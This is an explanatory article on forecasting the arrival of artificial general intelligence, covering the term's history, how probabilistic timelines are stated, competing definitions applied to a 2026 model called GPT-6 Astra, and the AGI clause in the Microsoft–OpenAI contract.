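# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence: definitions, contracts and the evidence for near dates

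## What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program that can beat every human but do nothing else is narrow AI. Nobody has settled which tasks count, or which people the machine has to match (an average adult, a working professional or the world's best specialist), so much of the argument about AGI is about what the term means. Several companies nevertheless aim to build it, and people who have to plan around those companies want to know when it will arrive. People in the field call a forecast of that date a timeline.

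### Where the term came from

Researchers were predicting artificial general intelligence decades before it had that name. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 another founder, Marvin Minsky, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, a list quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Neither prediction came true, and by the 1990s the subject was somewhat disreputable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls, in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that people who talked about building real thinking machines were seen as nutcases.

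The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that is usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud cared about whether a machine could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle in a person's place, regardless of whether it was conscious or resembled a brain. That is close to the economic definitions companies use now. He also expected real systems to be only roughly humanlike, and to bypass human equivalence rather than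 stop at it.

Gubrud's paper did little to spread the phrase. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative and asked friends for a better one. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. The book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years after choosing the title. He had reservations about the term, pointing out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. But he preferred it to "strong AI", which philosophers already used for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

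Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had narrowed the field to single tasks, such as Deep Blue's chess matches against Garry Kasparov, and who wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative, used to separate researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else.

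The goal then narrowed a little. Mitchell says that as robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, the common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which would exclude Minsky's example of greasing a car.

In April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter that gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018). The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) notes, this definition requires both breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do that work without a person directing each step. It doesn't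 specify how to measure "most", which could mean most jobs, hours or wages.

OpenAI's Charter has relied on a forecast from the start. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires knowing what counts as success. Eight years later, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), repeated the mission without defining AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the two documents and finds less about AGI in the new one and more about who holds power over AI.

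### How people state a forecast

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Today these are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text by predicting the next word and are then trained further by their developers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is one example. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent can open an expenses form, find the receipts and fill it in, while a chatbot would only explain the form.

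A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers or outside testers score models. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, measures how well a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on it and Astra's predecessor 65.7 per cent, according to OpenAI figures that Business Standard reported. These scores measure performance only on the tasks in the set, and much of the dispute about near dates is over whether that performance carries over to a job.

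Simon's 1965 forecast gave only a deadline, but careful forecasters now give probabilities. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AGI exists by the end of 2030 at 10 per cent, by the end of 2040 at 50 per cent, and by the end of 2100 at 80 per cent. Her median year is 2040, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If F(t) is the probability that AGI exists by the end of year t, the median is the year m for which F(m) = 0.5. The remaining 20 per cent covers arrival after 2100 or no arrival at all. Shortening her forecast to "AGI in 2040" misstates it, because she gives even odds that AGI will not exist by then, and 2040 need not be the single year she thinks most likely.

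The median also doesn't show how the probability is spread across the years. A second forecaster with the same median year might give 35 per cent by 2030, because he thinks current methods will either produce AGI soon or stall for a long time. For anyone planning for the next four years, these two forecasts are very different, and the probability by 2030 is more useful than the median. When the forecast comes from a group, the published figure is usually the middle member's answer, so up to half of the group may have given an earlier date, some of them a much earlier one.

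A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens. Some surveys, for example, ask when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives this century. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Her conditional median is 2050, but her unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so her unconditional median is later. Reporting 2050 without the condition makes her sound more confident of an early date than she is.

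A forecast can also be conditional on what people do. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether she could change that chance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore want forecasters to estimate how the dates would move under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. In their work, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, large language models did the primary drafting, while the researchers directed the work, checked facts and citations, and revised the text.

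### Three dates under one name

A forecast can give a clear probability and year but leave the event unclear. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that the date may refer to. The first is when a system first has the capability, most likely inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working. The third is transformation, when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance of power between states.

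These can be decades apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 2029 a laboratory builds a system that, in careful trials, does an accountant's whole job as well as a qualified accountant, including closing the monthly books, preparing the tax return, chasing missing invoices and answering the auditor's questions. The laboratory starts selling it two years later, but most firms don't buy it. Their ledgers are in old software, their insurers want to know who pays for a mistake, and the law still requires a qualified person to sign the audit. Small companies adopt it first, and large ones follow as they replace their old systems. It takes until 2047 for most firms to use it, and the effect on accountants' employment becomes clear in national statistics around 2050.

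Two forecasters who both foresaw every detail of that story could still give different dates for when AI will be able to do an accountant's job. A computer scientist might answer 2029, while an economist who takes the question to be about what happens to accountants might answer 2050. A survey would record a gap of twenty-one years, even though the two agree on everything that will happen. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist and economists forecast economic change, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both turn out right.

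It is uncertain how long the gaps will be. The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that software travels over existing networks almost at once, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, and that a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because trying a chatbot requires no commitment, whereas the firms in the example have to hand over their books. The possibility that AI could help deploy itself is a stronger reason to doubt the precedent, because electric motors could not help install themselves.

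Developers can also hold back deployment on purpose. Business Standard reported that OpenAI restricts Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities to a small group of vetted users. A dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely available, so people worried about that harm need to know when the ability will first exist. The later dates matter more to people planning schools or unemployment insurance, and leave more time to watch and adjust.

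Sorting out the three dates does not settle the whole disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that even when the definition is held constant, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. In the accountancy case, a third forecaster might argue that the 2029 system could not do the job at all, because the trials left out clients who lie and shoeboxes of unlabelled receipts. Her dispute with the computer scientist is about the facts, and better evidence could settle it. Asking each forecaster for all three dates is one way to tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about definitions.

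### The dispute in 2026

Stated views on when AGI arrives now differ by decades. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared on the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" that began with this model, the last one or the next, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Brockman avoided the question when asked whether OpenAI had officially declared AGI, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago, with the first language models. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, has been using Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. The median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute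 surveyed in spring 2026 gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Some of this disagreement is over what "AGI" means. Huang offered no definition, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained, so nobody can say how far his claim contradicts the panel's.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different dates. Benchmark results bear on capability, as do trends in the computing power behind models and in the length of the tasks they can finish. Experiments in which AI systems do AI research bear on how fast capability will grow, because a system that speeds up that research could bring every later date forward. Observations of paid work and figures on productivity and employment bear on deployment and transformation. In the accountancy example, they would have shown very little for years after 2029, even though the laboratory's result was real. Company leaders, researchers and forecasters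 draw on all of this evidence when they state dates, often without making clear which of the three dates they mean.

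## Competing definitions of AGI, applied to one system

Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but he did not define the term. Some people define AGI by the paid work a system can do, others by how its test results compare with those of humans, and a few mainly by how quickly it learns something new. Astra meets the loosest of these definitions. For most of the others, nobody can tell yet whether it qualifies, because the measurement needed to decide is missing.

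### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is attractive because the economy already supplies a list of tasks with a price on each. But whether a system meets the definition can depend on how one measures "most". For example, a system that is better at law and accounting than at cleaning and nursing might be able to do the whole job of 40 per cent of workers, who together earn 55 per cent of all wages. That system could do most of the work as measured by wages, but not as measured by jobs.

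Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

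*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, finds two further problems with the Charter's wording. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined market value, although they may show up indirectly in the sales of books and films. And a system creates economic value only after somebody deploys it. The paper therefore proposes defining AGI by what a system could do. It also questions whether the Charter's "work" includes physical work. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which the paper takes as a sign that physical work is excluded.

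### Performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle. They put performance in the rows of a grid and breadth in the columns, with examples from 2023. Fletcher and Khan's example of performance without breadth is Google's search engine, which has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade but which nobody has called AGI.

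| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowds of people doing small online tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
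| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled" adults are those who have the skill being tested, so testers would compare a system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system earns a level in the general column by reaching it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall.

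The grid also shows how far apart other people's definitions are. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they were so general. Morris and colleagues place that claim at Level 1 and the Charter at Level 4. Most other definitions fit best at Level 2. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using definitions three levels apart.

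The grid lacks a test for generality, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the general column and what share of them a system must master. They expect a very high share but not all, since individual people also fail at some things. It is easier to show that a system falls short, which takes several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) read the grid as putting the systems of about 2024 at Emerging. They propose five levels of generality instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. The objection is fair, since a system that handles law, tax and translation but cannot plan a holiday fits neither column.

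In March 2026, a partly overlapping group at Google DeepMind proposed a way to build the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks, many for each faculty, under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system beats.

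Burnell and colleagues draw that sample from adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 scale uses skilled adults. Suppose a model drafts contracts better than 97 per cent of people who finished school, most of whom have never drafted one, but better than only 35 per cent of contract lawyers. It would rank near the top of the human range for that task on the 2026 scale but below Competent on the 2023 scale.

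The new scale is harder in another way. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would do so. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the share, but if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only one in eleven.

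The scheme is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, and they find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real models. It defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To make this testable, it uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistics on test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, divided among narrower skills. A system's total score is T = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, and the system is AGI when T reaches 100.

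| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Three abilities showed no gain. The retrieval score stayed at 4 because both models got no marks for avoiding hallucinations. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Its tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit amnesia and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

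Users get round a model's lack of long-term memory by pasting everything relevant into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They help with an afternoon's work, but the researchers think they fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context.

The total deserves less trust than the table. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one choice among many and that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory. If the three memory abilities counted double, GPT-5 would fall from 57 to 50 per cent and GPT-4 from 27 to 25. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but in a sum, strong scores can offset weak ones. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, both models would get zero. The method also gives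 no reason to assume that the remaining 43 points will be as easy to gain as the first 57, so a score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that 57 per cent of the work is done.

Hendrycks and colleagues also leave economic value out of their definition. They reject the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They exclude physical skill too. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory domains from a list of sixteen human abilities. That paper takes its scores for a frontier model from their original table, although they meant people to grade newer systems themselves. Different graders may reach different totals, because the method describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions.

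### How fast a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks all of these definitions are wrong to measure skill. He argued in 2019 that with enough training data, a developer can make a system good at almost any known task without making it any better at unknown ones. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

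Two systems might prepare tax returns equally well, even though one trained on ten million completed returns and the other read only the tax code and a dozen examples. Chollet would call the second far more intelligent because it needed far fewer examples to learn the task. A customer would have no reason to prefer either until parliament rewrote the tax code, when the second could adapt more easily. Fletcher and Khan find a similar emphasis on learning elsewhere in academic work. Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Companies say much less about learning in their definitions.

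Efficiency is hard to measure in practice because testers need to know what a system met in training, and developers often don't disclose that. Chollet tried to solve this with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be new to whoever takes them. Efficiency is also a rate, so someone has to decide how efficient a system must be to count as AGI. The usual choice is "as efficient as a person", which doesn't specify which person.

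### Every human ability, or no AGI at all

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, uses the term AGI only for a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. Burnell and colleagues describe a "historic moment" in almost the same words. Changing "most" to "all" means that a system fails if it lacks even one of these capabilities. A system with GPT-5's memory would fail however well it did at mathematics.

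Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". His 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace describes a system that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on tasks that take a person days or weeks. Developers could run a very large number of copies at once. This definition requires more expertise and autonomy than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It might be less demanding in other respects, because a system that matched a laureate in biology but was slow with a mouse pointer would lose marks only under the Hendrycks definition.

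Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea of general intelligence. He argues that humans are specialised for the problems they face, so nobody's intelligence is general. Ben Goertzel had the same worry when he adopted the term. LeCun still expects machines to match people eventually, though by other methods than today's language models. A defender of the term can answer that "general" never had to mean "universal", since a person can learn surgery, law or chess without being able to learn everything.

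### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

| What has to be shown | Astra | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (Charter) | Unknown | Trials of whole jobs, sampled by wages, against people who hold those jobs |
| Emerging AGI, Level 1 | Passes | Already clear |
| Competent AGI, Level 2 | Unknown | An agreed set of cognitive tasks with scores for skilled adults |
| Above the median on ten faculties | Unknown | Tests for the four faculties that lack good ones, and a human sample |
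| 100 per cent on ten abilities | Probably fails | A full grading, starting with recall from one day to the next |
| Human efficiency at learning (Chollet) | Unknown | Practice needed to master tasks that its training did not cover |
| All human cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) | Unknown | One confirmed gap would settle it against Astra |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Unknown | Projects lasting weeks, judged by leading specialists in many fields |
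| General intelligence as such (LeCun) | No verdict | No measurement would help |

Astra passes at Level 1 because ChatGPT had already reached that level in 2023. "Probably fails" is a guess based on the rules of the psychometric test, since Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores in October 2025, eleven months before Astra came out. A score of 100 per cent requires full marks on everything, from never inventing facts to reacting quickly, and they thought that unlikely within a year.

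Astra failed to complete more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which is some evidence that it doesn't outperform humans as the Charter's definition requires. But the score doesn't include a comparison with office workers on the same tasks, and the benchmark's tasks weren't chosen in proportion to wages. ARC-AGI scores come closest to measuring AGI by Chollet's definition, but they measure a model together with its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory.

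Even with all these measurements, people could still disagree, because whoever takes them has to settle questions that the definitions leave open. For example, to test whether Astra matches accountants at closing the monthly books, testers must first choose the accountants. Trainees, typical professionals and the best partner in the firm would set three different standards.

Testers also have to decide which tools Astra may use. If Astra's harness saves notes on an accounting client to a file and opens the file next month, they must decide whether Astra remembers the client. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They concede that this has odd results, since a calculator doesn't make a person more intelligent and a history test with internet access measures only the ability to search. Hendrycks and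 colleagues would probably call the notes file a workaround. Their idea of real long-term memory is closer to a component that keeps adjusting the model itself as it gains experience. Two honest testers could therefore watch Astra do the same thing, and one could give it full marks for memory while the other gave it none.

Reliability can change the result even more. If closing the books takes 20 steps and Astra gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole job right 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36 per cent. It would look like a professional if scored on single steps, but not if scored on whole jobs. Repeated attempts raise the score instead. A system that solves a problem 40 per cent of the time will, given five independent tries, find the answer at least once in 92 per cent of cases. This is very useful if someone can easily recognise the right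 answer, but of little use if checking takes as long as doing the work.

Definitions of AGI often omit cost. Suppose Astra can do the monthly close, but the computing costs $900 and an accountant charges $300. Nobody would buy it, but it would still pass under most of these definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the notion researchers use in surveys, requires machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better.

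### The case that existing models already qualify

The most serious argument that AGI is already here came out months before Astra. Early in 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's account of it, quotes Chen's conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

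Chen and his co-authors argue from how people judge one another. People credit a person with general intelligence if she is competent in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with some depth in each. Nobody requires her to be perfect, master every field or make revolutionary discoveries. The paper sorts the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and his co-authors hold that frontier models have passed the first two. As evidence for the first, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which human judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual people.

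They also reply to the usual objections. Language models make things up, but humans have false memories and cognitive biases. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and no one thought him less intelligent for it. They argue that greater autonomy makes a system more consequential but not more intelligent.

Much of this is right. People do hold machines to standards that no individual meets, and the arithmetic on the ten faculties suggests that few humans would beat the median in all of them. But the argument works better for abilities that many intelligent adults lack, such as solving olympiad problems, than for those that nearly everyone has, such as remembering at least some of what a colleague said the day before, where GPT-5 scored zero. Chen and his co-authors could answer that a person with severe amnesia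 may still be highly intelligent, and I think most readers would agree, but that person would struggle to hold down most jobs.

That exchange illustrates an objection in a blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), that the four move from talking about general intelligence to using the term "AGI". "General intelligence" may be a quality of mind that an amnesiac retains, but OpenAI and its investors use "AGI" to mean something that can do people's work. Showing that a system has general intelligence therefore doesn't establish that it is AGI in their sense.

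The other reply is that the definition is too permissive. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tests a simplified claim of this kind against five families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It succeeds only under the definition that counts performance on chosen tasks. It fails under the levels of Morris and colleagues, the psychometric score and Chollet's learning efficiency, and it can't be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI has replaced labour. The claim's weakness is the word "many". "A well-educated adult" sounds like the demanding standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the claim leaves out their ten-part test, so whoever makes it can choose tasks that the system does well.

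Aguilera Briones's argument is good as a diagnosis but weaker as a refutation, because he wrote the claim he is refuting himself. That claim is cruder than the *Nature* comment, which names several domains and requires depth in each. His evidence on the systems dates from 2024 and 2025. In fairness to the permissive view, he also acknowledges that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid tasks, insisting on some further kind of generality can look like letting metaphysics obscure a plain fact.

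### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

The choice of definition can decide the verdict, so it matters who chooses. Aguilera Briones proposes recording five things about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it and with what disclosure. OpenAI wrote the Charter and also builds the systems that people apply it to. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but even if a manufacturer writes an excellent safety standard, people want someone else to do the inspecting. Google DeepMind is in the same position, which is a good reason for Burnell and colleagues to want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results.

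An interested party could do the most damage, unnoticed, by revising the definition of AGI. If a developer's model fails the memory tests and the developer then decides that memory was never essential, the result changes although the model has not. Aguilera Briones proposes fixing the threshold in advance, recording every change, and applying no change to results already known. These rules would also bind sceptics who add a new requirement each time a system meets the old one.

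Besides asking these questions about authority, Aguilera Briones grades each definition low, partial or high on five points: whether people can test it, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whom it compares the system with, and whether its meaning is stable over time. The Charter gets "partial" on all five. These grades are less useful than his questions because they are one man's opinion. He chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did the scoring, and he acknowledges that no independent scorer has yet tried to reproduce the results.

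He addresses them mainly to governments that take their definitions from abroad. A state that writes a foreign company's threshold into its own law may keep that threshold long after changing suppliers. He sees no harm in borrowing a definition as long as the state can audit it, contest revisions, certify systems itself and abandon the definition if it stops serving the public. He also doesn't think it is enough to hand the job to a national ministry or a favoured domestic firm, because either would have its own interests in when AGI arrives.

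## AGI as a term in contracts and financing

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies therefore had to agree by contract on who would define AGI, who would certify that a system had met the definition, and who could revise it, which are the questions Aguilera Briones would ask about any definition. Their answers changed as they renegotiated, and in April 2026 they stopped making payments depend on AGI. Much of this history comes from the companies' announcements, but some comes only from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people involved, and the claim that the AGI clause no longer exists is an inference.

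### The 2019 licence and the $100 billion test

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2019 it needed far more money to train its models. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI said at the time that building a product could have covered its costs but would have changed its focus. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this announcement and the later ones that changed its terms.

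Microsoft could sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, but its commercial rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI also set up a subsidiary in which investors could make up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. These two limits let OpenAI sell investors a share in the years before AGI and keep AGI itself for the nonprofit's mission. In a 2023 passage that Willison reproduces, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI handing the investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running the company for the benefit of humanity.

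A contract that depends on AGI needs a way to determine when it has arrived, and Willison points out that this requires something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so this account depends on The Information's reading of the documents.

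Hendrycks and colleagues rejected this test as a definition of AGI, but it makes more sense as a repayment term. Microsoft, one of those early investors, would have been in a weak position if OpenAI could declare AGI and take back its technology before the investors had a realistic prospect of being paid. A hundredfold return on $1 billion is $100 billion, which fits this reading, although the reported total covers several investors whose individual limits may have differed.

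The test's weakness is the word "ability". A company's past profits appear in its accounts, but the profits its systems could earn are a forecast. In March 2026 OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month but wasn't close to making a profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). If OpenAI kept a fifth of that revenue as profit, it would need about 21 years to earn $100 billion. But under the reported wording, it could have argued that its newest model was already able to earn that much from customers it had not signed up yet. Microsoft could have replied that the forecast left out the cost of the data centres needed to serve them, and an accountant could not have settled the dispute from OpenAI's books.

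### The expert panel and the 2026 amendment

In January 2025 Microsoft described the partnership without mentioning AGI. It would keep its access to OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, all through 2030, when the contract ended. (An API is the channel through which other companies' software uses a model. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, hosted this one.)

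The published terms mentioned AGI again in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) that an independent expert panel would "now" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The word "now" implies that OpenAI had not needed a panel's approval before, although the reported profit test would have limited when it could declare AGI.

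The companies changed these terms again on April 27, 2026. The table compares what they announced on the two occasions.

| Right or duty | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence is exclusive, and so is Azure's right to host the API | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
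| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own attempts at AGI with OpenAI's technology | Limits on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

By October 2025, much less depended on AGI than in 2019. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products for years, including any developed after AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". Verification of AGI would have ended the revenue share, the exclusivity and any remaining years of Microsoft's access to research methods. These methods include the confidential techniques that OpenAI uses to develop its models, as well as models built only for research or internal use. They do not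 include the weights of finished models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

Access to the methods mattered more because the October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits, but described them as significantly above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

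The panel was an improvement because it gave the final decision to someone other than the company that would gain from a declaration. But the companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how long the panel would have to decide or which definition it would apply. On February 27, 2026, the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. Outsiders could not tell whether that definition was still the $100 billion test, which would have required the panel to have at least as much expertise in accounting as in computer science.

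Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement doesn't contain the word AGI.

Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is dead, "as far as I can tell", and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. Quartz also concludes that Microsoft's entitlement no longer depends on AGI. They are almost certainly right about the payments, because it is hard to see what else "technology progress" could refer to. The exclusive rights that AGI would have ended are also gone. It is less certain whether Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods still depends on AGI. Under the October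 terms, that access would last through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and neither company announced a change in April. If that term still applies, a panel could end Microsoft's access a few years early.

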